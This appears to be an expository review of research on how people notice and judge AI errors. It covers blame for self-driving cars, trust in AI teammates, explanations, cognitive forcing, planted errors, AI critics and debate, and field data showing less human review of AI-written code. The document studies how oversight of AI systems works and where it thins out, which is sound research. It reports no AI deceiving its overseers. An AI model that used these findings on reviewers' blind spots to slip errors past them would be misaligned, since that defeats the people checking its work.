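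The researchers worry that juries will go too easy on the makers of such cars, and suggest that national regulators may have to set the safety standards. They compare their result with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a film, but investigators found no evidence of this. One crash is weak support, and jurors hear far more evidence than the participants, who read a short scenario. But if the same pattern holds at work, an employee who approves an AI agent's bad decision may take most of the blame, and the agent's maker would then have less reason to make the agent's errors easy to see.

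*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes other studies of blame with conflicting results. In one, people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another, people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it, and put more blame on the automation and its designers.

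Findings may disagree partly because researchers count different parties as "the machine". Gall and Stanton cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, in which people blamed an automated car less than a human driver but blamed its manufacturer and the government more. Researchers who asked only about the car would therefore find people lenient, while those who asked about everybody behind it might find the opposite. This can't explain the leniency in Awad and colleagues' experiments, where the ratings already included the company.

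Some people may find it odd to be asked how much they blame a machine. Gall and Stanton describe a study of a military dilemma in which 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent, but only 51% were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. A low blame rating could mean that the participant thinks the machine did little wrong, or that they don't think machines can be blamed at all.

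### The average driver as a standard

An obvious way to judge an automated car is to ask whether it crashes less often than a human driver, but the answer depends on which human driver people have in mind.

Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers are careful and crash once per million miles, while the other 10 are reckless and crash ten times as often. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. An automated car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles is 21% safer than the average driver, but a careful driver who switches to it becomes 50% more likely to crash. The car would have to be 47% safer than average to match the careful drivers.

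| Who switches to the automated car | Change in total crashes |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −21% |
| Only the reckless drivers | −45% |
| Only the careful drivers | +24% |

A regulator who expects everyone to switch could reasonably approve this car, and a careful driver could reasonably refuse to ride in it. If drivers overrate their driving the way participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment overrated their own estimates compared with a stranger's, many probably think they are more careful than they are and would ask for a safer car than their record justifies.

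Survey answers about how much safer than a human driver a car should be are therefore hard to interpret unless the question specifies which driver it means. Someone who answers "twice as safe" may want a car much safer than their own driving or, if they are picturing a drunk driver, one barely safer than the average driver. Their answer also doesn't show whether they would refuse a cheap and convenient ride.

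Crash rates are also hard to compare fairly. An automated fleet that operates only in certain cities or in good weather should be compared with people driving on the same streets in the same conditions. Drivers often don't report minor bumps, while a company's sensors may record all of them, which makes the automated cars look worse.

Fatal crashes are harder to overlook, but they are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance (e^−3) of driving 300 million miles without one. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that it was safer. If its software changed in the meantime, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the current version.

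A self-driving car that was clearly safer than every human driver would still crash sometimes. If people respond to those crashes as they did to the forecasting model's mistakes, some will go back to driving themselves, even after seeing that the car drives better than they do.

### Rank and human likeness in an AI teammate

Gall and Stanton tested trust and blame in a setting closer to a team than the experiments above, in which drivers and forecasters had no working relationship with the machine. In a simple air traffic game, 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate recommended routes. Each person played 24 rounds of up to 40 seconds with six different teammates. Three had a human face and greeted the player aloud, and three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each teammate wore one, two or three stars to show its military rank, while the player always had two.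 All six made the same number of mistakes.

The researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or steering the aircraft by hand as a lack of trust. After each round, players rated from 1 to 7 how responsible their partner was for the team's errors and problems.

Players accepted more recommendations from the human-like teammates than from the machine-like ones. The odds of acceptance were 0.68 times as high for the machine-like teammates, so if players accepted 20% of recommendations from the human-like teammates, they would accept about 15% from the machine-like ones. Players also accepted more recommendations from one-star teammates than from three-star ones. They blamed the three-star human-like teammate more than the one-star human-like teammate, by an average of 0.62 points, or 0.92 points in the harder rounds.

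Gall and Stanton suggest that people apply social rules to human-like machines, and so hold a senior one more responsible, as they would a human boss. The experiment gives this only weak support. When the researchers asked whether each teammate had acted as a leader or a follower, the six averages were almost identical (3.75 to 3.95 out of 7), so the stars may not have changed how players saw their teammates. Alternatively, the question may have been a poor one, since all the teammates did the same job whatever their stars.

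Accepting recommendations is also an imperfect measure of trust. Players failed to accept 79% of them, but someone busy with eight aircraft may ignore good advice because they have no time to read it. The analysis seems to treat more than 8,000 decisions as independent, although they came from only 31 people, which would make chance differences look more certain than they are.

The paper's title says that human-like teammates of low rank get less blame, and its summary adds that their human partners accept more blame. But players rated only their partner's responsibility, and someone who doesn't blame a partner may blame themselves, the difficulty of the round or nobody. The experiment also compared only kinds of AI, with no human teammate making the same mistakes, so it can't show whether players were harder on an AI than they would have been on a person.

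### What people say they expect

Players also explained in writing which teammates they trusted and blamed most. Some expected more of the senior ones. One player blamed a three-star teammate because they "Expected more from 3-star agents", and another excused a junior one as the least experienced. The agents had no experience and differed only in appearance, voice and stars, so these players were judging software by a standard for human colleagues.

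People also expect machines to have particular strengths and weaknesses. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought the statistical model was better than a person at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from its mistakes and improving with practice. These expectations suited a fixed formula. Language models can make obvious mistakes, so a user who expects them not to may be surprised and may watch for the wrong kind of error.

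Surveys can record such expectations, but people may not act on them. When players in the air traffic game explained why they trusted one teammate least, they cited low rank but never high rank. One who trusted a three-star teammate wrote that its stars and human features suggested better judgement. Yet players as a group had accepted more recommendations from the one-star teammates. If Gall and Stanton had only asked which teammates players trusted, they might have reported the opposite of what players did.

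There was a similar mismatch in the forecasting experiments, where most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human then bet on the human. A questionnaire about confidence would have missed that preference, and it would be a poor measure of whether people notice failures.

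## Experiments on ways to help people notice and judge AI errors

Researchers have tried many ways to help people notice an AI's errors, and each also tests an explanation of why people miss them. Warning people should help if they overestimate the system, and planting extra errors should help if errors are so rare that people stop looking for them. These tests are imperfect, because a remedy can work for a reason its designers didn't have in mind, and a weak version can fail even when it targets the right cause.

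A remedy may only change how suspicious people are of all the AI's advice, right or wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The reported totals imply that they overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. The researchers varied, among other things, how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether it explained it in ordinary language. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

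Extra suspicion would help these people catch more errors, but it would also lead them to reject an even larger number of correct pieces of advice. The bell-curve model of signal detection theory predicts that if they overrode 50% of the wrong advice instead of 39%, they would also override 38% of the right advice instead of 28%. For every 100 pieces of advice, they would reject about 3 more wrong ones and 8 more right ones.

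### Warnings and coordination training

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) followed up the drone experiments by comparing two kinds of training with ordinary training, again with a hidden experimenter playing the AI pilot. Of the 30 teams, ten received ordinary training, ten received a warning about the pilot, and ten practised coordinating with it. All three groups had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

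The warned teams saw slides that described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. During practice, their pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning. For the coordination teams, the pilot set a good example during practice by sending information early and asking for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60. In the real missions, the pilot followed the same script for all teams.

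The coordination teams overcame more of the pilot's failures than the teams with ordinary training. They also photographed targets more efficiently and volunteered more information for each request they made. The warned teams did no better than those with ordinary training. They reported more trust in the pilot at the end than the other teams did, but only on a single question about trust, not on a longer questionnaire.

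This suggests that the teams' main difficulty was keeping the pilot supplied with information, rather than expecting too much of it. However, the researchers had expected coordination training to help when a display failed (it didn't) and the warning to help when the pilot failed. The result needs repeating because it was unpredicted and came from ten teams per group, each facing three failures by the pilot. Success also required getting the photograph in time, so the coordination teams may have noticed no more failures than the others.

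The warning may have failed because "prone to mistakes" doesn't tell people which mistakes to look for. Skitka's students missed many errors after a similar warning. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* learned exactly which of their programs were defective and caught more defects in the next round, though practice could also explain the improvement. Telling people how accurate a system is also fails to show them which answers to doubt. Yin and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it.

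### Explanations

Explaining an AI's answers should help people notice the wrong ones, because they can check the reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that a person and the AI together could do better than either alone.

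Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer to the logic question. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

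In all three tasks, none of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than showing them the AI's confidence alone. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more likely to accept its answers either way. Poor explanations are unlikely to be the reason for the lack of improvement, because a human expert's explanations did no better than the AI's on the reviews.

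For the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this led them to rely on the AI less.

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Judging a review took people about 17 seconds, so the highlighting could save them little work. In the West Midlands Police case, by contrast, a link to a list of fixtures would have let somebody check the supposed match in seconds. If the effort of checking does matter, an explanation should give people a quick way to test the answer rather than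 argue for it.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence score shows people which answers to doubt if it is low when the AI is likely to be wrong. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. In that half, 28% of the AI's answers were wrong, compared with 4% in the other half.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show how much the scores helped, because no participant saw the AI's answers without them. The researchers also had to correct the scores first, since the model's original scores were a poor guide to how often it was right.

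The eighth error came with a high confidence score, which gave people less reason to examine it than if they had seen no score. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, note that AI systems may fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. A confidence score then reassures people when they need a warning, like the green ticks that made people surer of an agent's wrong answers.

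Bansal and colleagues also tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. They explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still couldn't work out the right answer.

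### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If people give less weight to contrary evidence once they have seen a machine's answer, making them think before they see it should help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that do this, which they call cognitive forcing. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them revise. Another showed the suggestion only when people clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

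The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
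| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, so seeing the AI's answer early was probably part of the problem. People who never saw the AI's answer did much better than those in the forcing designs, so the timing can't have been the whole problem. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a pause or a button.

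Forcing didn't improve results overall because the AI was usually right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. If that small drop is real, forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 80% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, forcing would lower people's overall accuracy by about 4 points, and would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

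People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who picks the design that staff prefer might therefore pick the one with which they miss the most AI errors.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among these people, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing which ingredient to remove, so they may have differed more in how well they completed the task than in whether they noticed the error.

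Results from other tasks conflict. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced overreliance and improved predictions of diabetes.

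### Planted errors

If people miss errors because they rarely see any, adding some on purpose should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and after each one the computer circled the T and told the student to look at it.

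Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very low. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, planting targets raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, again without a significant change in false alarms. A general increase in suspicion would have raised both rates, so planting improved the students' ability to detect targets.

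The researchers tracked the students' eyes to find out why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. They did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were no more ready to recognise a target once they had looked at it, so in this experiment planting didn't work by reversing either of the two likely causes of the prevalence effect. In another of the experiments, students got no better at finding a kind of target that the researchers never planted.

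That is a serious limitation for reviewing AI work, because reviewers often don't know what kind of error to expect. Planting invented citations in an AI's reports might help reviewers spot others, but probably wouldn't help them notice a missing argument. Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. In the first experiment, one display in six was a plant, and students spent about 8% longer on ordinary displays without a target.

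Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that did not reduce the prevalence effect, including filming people, making them wait before they answered, and showing them which parts of a display they had not looked at. Telling people to pick the item that most resembled the target did eliminate the effect, and they often picked the target when there was one. But they also had to pick an item when there was no target, so every display without a target produced a false alarm. When experimenters then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

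*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that airports already use to insert images of bombs, guns or knives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. Screeners learn at once when they have caught a planted image, and airports use the results to identify those who need more training. But some of the images look unrealistic, for instance because of visual artefacts, so screeners might learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. Airports' use of the method shows that it is practical, but the evidence that it improves the detection of other targets comes mainly from laboratories.

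Planting errors in an AI's output also lets researchers measure how often people catch them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points, but only 29% of those wrong by two.

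### A second AI as critic

Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly missed silent defects because they never ran a test that could expose them. A second AI can help by giving people specific possible errors to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also invented some. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

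Those models are out of date, but newer critics still raise false alarms and miss errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The AI flagged 316 possible mistakes in a sample of 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 (83%) of them. That is less than one false flag per paper on average, which a reader could easily deal with. In a separate test, the AI found 60% of 90 mistakes researchers had inserted.

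Different critics can catch errors that others miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when someone combines several critics. Five critics that each raised 0.9 false alarms per paper could produce more than four per paper, unless they raised the same ones.

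#### Debates between AI systems

The critic can also argue directly with the first AI while a person judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Hearing two AIs argue opposite sides improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy by more, from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

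It is less clear that debate is better than simply asking a good model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which structured help from AI gave people no overall advantage over consulting the model in the ordinary way. The researchers point out that earlier experiments favouring debate had compared it with an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A normal adviser is right much more often, so it is harder to beat. They knew of no published experiment in which people given such structured help judged better than people who freely consulted a leading model.

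### Aiming the checks

A remedy that slows every decision can remove the reason for using the AI. People who must answer every question before they see the AI's answer have already done the work they hoped the AI would do for them. If a review takes 17 seconds to judge, waiting 30 seconds for each AI suggestion would nearly triple the time.

The usual reply is that people can save the slow checks for the risky cases. Bansal and colleagues' figures give an estimate of how much time this could save. Suppose a person catches 60% of the errors in the reviews they check. Checking all 50 reviews takes about 14 minutes and catches an average of 4.8 of the 8 errors. Checking only the 25 doubtful ones takes half as long and catches 4.2, whereas checking 25 at random would catch 2.4.

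An AI can also choose what people should check when no confidence score is available. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o looked for likely errors in its own labels for about 50,000 pictures, so that people could correct them. People checked 2,805 labels that were already right, compared with 4,866 when researchers chose the same number of labels at random. The difference was smaller for pictures of cars, where people checked 594 correct labels instead of 704.

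Finding the doubtful cases helps only if people can judge them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test with 122 questions that a model was unsure about, 76 of which it had got wrong. People who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers found no such overreliance among them. This suggests picking out the doubtful cases and then hiding the AI's answers from the people judging them.

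Directing people's checks to certain cases also leaves the other cases unchecked. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts looked for brief arousals in sleep recordings. One expert who saw the AI's marks from the start checked only those marks, and so could not have found any arousals the AI had missed.

Reviewers can catch errors that the AI misses by also checking some cases it didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the American food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, while 27 reached it by adding ordinary reviews. These numbers depend on the researchers' assumptions, including that 80% of flags are correct, but in general,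 ordinary reviews can catch kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

Most of these remedies have had little testing in ordinary work. The experiments on warnings, coordination training, explanations and forcing used volunteers, mostly on short tasks with low stakes. Researchers have tried AI critics on real papers and real training data, but those tests mainly show what the critics can find, not whether busy staff act on it.

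Employers can also base checks on how much harm an error would do. They can require a slow, independent check before an agent makes a large payment or deletes records, however confident the agent is, and check only occasionally when it drafts routine letters.

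## Observations of people working with AI systems

Experimenters who plant errors know how many there are to find, but in ordinary work nobody knows the total because people can record only the errors they notice. A missed error that never causes visible trouble looks the same in the records as correct work.

This makes people look better at catching errors than they are. Suppose an AI agent makes 100 errors, its reviewers catch 40, and 10 of the other 60 come to light later because they cause trouble. The company's records then show 50 errors, of which the reviewers caught 40, so their detection rate appears to be 80% when it is really 40%. If *d* is the true detection rate and *s* is the share of missed errors that surface later, the apparent rate is

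*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*).

If no missed errors ever surface, even a careless reviewer appears to catch 100%.

If the reviewers became less careful, they might catch only 20 of the 100 errors. If one in six missed errors still surfaced, the records would show about 33 errors instead of 50. A manager might conclude that the agent had improved, even though it made as many errors as before and more of them got past review.

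Many of the available records come from software companies. Programmers there usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts a change as reverted if, within 30 days, a later pull request with "revert" in its title refers to it. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of changes, but it misses defects that nobody notices, that surface after 30 days, or that a programmer repairs without undoing the change.

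An employer could estimate the total number of errors, including unseen ones, by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found. The second person caught 30% of the errors the first person found, so the 30 they found are probably about 30% of the total, which would be about 100. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to miss the same errors. That is likely with silent defects, since almost everyone in *Looks Fine to Me* missed the one about back-to-back classes.

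### What programmers check

Interviews can at least show where people look for errors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who regularly used coding agents at work. The researchers and 12 of the programmers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker than in 2026 and the programmers mostly gave them small tasks.

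The programmers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions for it, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised after it made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later, and made a different one in another part of the project.

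The programmers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some glanced at its log, or suspected trouble when it ran for unusually long. Interrupting it to correct a mistake often failed, and one programmer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the programmers could do without live monitoring because the agents finished small tasks quickly. If so, not watching would be riskier with an agent that works alone for hours.

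Programmers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and how much they checked depended on what the code was for. One programmer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on the programmer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. These habits fit the theory that people check more when an error would do more harm.

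To save time, the programmers also used four rules of thumb, each of which can let errors through.

| Rule of thumb | How an error can get through |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent departs from the plan, or makes a mistake while following it |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests don't cover the requirement that the code breaks |
| A quick look will show any problems | The code looks normal, or the agent's summary of it is wrong |
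| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The person doesn't know enough to recognise the error |

One programmer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Reviewing every line may not be effective oversight, because a beginner in a language can't easily tell working code from code that only looks right. Another programmer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents run on the same language model.

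A third argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. This is true in principle, but somebody would have to check that the tests covered every requirement.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these rules necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They have a good case, since the programmers had to review an agent's code again after every revision in case something else had changed. But the researchers don't know how many errors got through, so they can't say which rules are safe enough to use.

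### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

Researchers can use complete logs of a team's messages to trace who made an error and who caught it. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) did this for a team of one scientist and several AI agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The team used intense X-rays to map how tiny particles, including rod-shaped ones, were packed together in a thin sample. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and mapped the results. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions.

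AI models later went through the logs and identified 392 corrections. For most of these, they also identified who had introduced the error. The table shows who first caught the specialist agents' errors.

| Errors by the specialist agents | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the agent that made the error | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Caught by another specialist agent | 1 | 11 | 2 |
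| Caught by the lead agent | 12 | 31 | 23 |
| Caught by the scientist | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

The scientist caught about 12% of these errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The scientist also caught 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's errors. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, such as a wrong data folder and a number off by a factor of ten.

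The logs include only the errors that somebody caught, so these percentages aren't detection rates. If the specialist agents had made another 20 errors in the third session that nobody noticed, the scientist would have caught 19% of that session's errors instead of 26%. The table also shows only who caught each error first. When an agent corrected itself within a minute, the scientist had little chance to notice the error and no need to. In each session, about a third or more of the corrections only fixed a mistaken statement, with nothing else to repair. The scientist's low share therefore doesn't show carelessness.

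The scientist often caught different kinds of errors than the agents did. In the third session, for example, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a map that the measurements were still spaced 0.05 mm apart on a grid. The agent that chose the positions found that its program was not applying the setting and fixed the program.

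The scientist also noticed that the measurements were drifting towards areas where the rods stood upright in a hexagonal pattern, and away from areas where they lay in layers. This led the agents to find a bias in how they chose positions. Another time, the scientist saw that the analysis gave a direction for the rods in places where the data contained no valid signal.

In these cases the scientist compared the results with how they should look, whereas the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. An agent that looks up a setting and finds 0.01 mm learns its value, but not whether it has any effect. The scientist could see the error in the map because the map would have looked different if the setting had worked. But an agent drew the map, so the scientist depended on an agent for this check too.

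The scientist's share may have risen in the third session because the team spent less of its effort getting the system to run. Contributions about method or science, where a scientist's judgement helps most, rose from 46% of the total in the first session to 61% in the third. The scientist had also had two sessions to learn how the agents failed. Part of the rise may be chance, because there were so few errors.

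The labelling isn't perfect either. A person who checked 21 of the corrections agreed with every step of the AI models' account in 18 of them. The study covers only one scientist, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from that scientist's skill and habits.

### More code and less human review

The beamline logs cover a few dozen hours of work by one team. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees took part in the analysis.

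Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, those active in April 2026 opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that using AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

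Despite the extra work, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%.

Code quality may have held up. He and his colleagues point out that developers should have had to revert more code if weaker review had let more defects through. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company had also introduced AI reviewers, which may have caught defects that people used to catch.

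The other reading is that people went on noticing about as many problems per change while more defects went unnoticed. A revert requires both a defect and somebody who notices it, so roughly

revert rate = defect rate × chance that someone notices the defect and reverts the change.

If 4% of changes are defective and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 6% are defective and developers notice and revert only a third of them, the rate is still 2%. The revert rate can therefore stay flat while quality falls, if developers notice a smaller share of the defects.

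A simpler version of this reading, that reviewers kept up and examined each change as closely as before, doesn't fit the company's records.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Had a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Had human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Had an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

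Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no formal human review. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which about 99 had none, so the number of changes without formal human review grew about ninefold.

The third row roughly shows how often people approved work without asking for anything. AI had written about 90% of the pull requests by the end, so most of these silent approvals were of AI work. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals a month as before but still commented on only about three pull requests. These figures come from a customer's records, not from a company that sells the agents and so has an interest in the results. A silent approval doesn't necessarily mean a careless review, because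 the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong.

Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

One sign that defects may have increased is He and colleagues' estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could have repaired defects in new AI-written code, or old defects that developers finally had time for. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data on which bug each fix addressed.

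He and colleagues conclude that AI caused no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower or hidden harms. The evidence supports that conclusion. Developers would probably have reverted a change that crashed the product, but they might not have reverted one that gave a few customers a slightly wrong total. There was also less human review, so people had fewer chances to catch such a defect before the merge.

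*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software vendor Faros on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual output. Bugs per developer could rise because each developer produces more code, but that doesn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request. Better monitoring might, since a company that looks harder for incidents will record more of them.

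*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed traces of AI. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people whose work got little review. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time. They may have been paying less attention, but comments per line would also fall if AI wrote longer code.

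### Believing that AI saves time

Developers at a company with an official target may honestly believe that AI is helping them and still be wrong about how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such beliefs with measurements in a trial at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

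The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but in fact they had taken 19% longer. For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, this means they took about 71 minutes with it and thought they had taken about 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from the times developers reported for each task, so the developers' own figures contradicted their overall impression. The mistake is easy to make because developers did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They were also free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't seem useful, so they must sometimes have used it when it slowed them down.

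This trial measured speed, not missed errors. The developers misjudged the AI's effect on how long their tasks took, even though people can time a task with a clock. They would have even less information for judging how many defects the AI had left in their code.

The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. With only 16 developers, the true slowdown could also have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect or a small slowdown.

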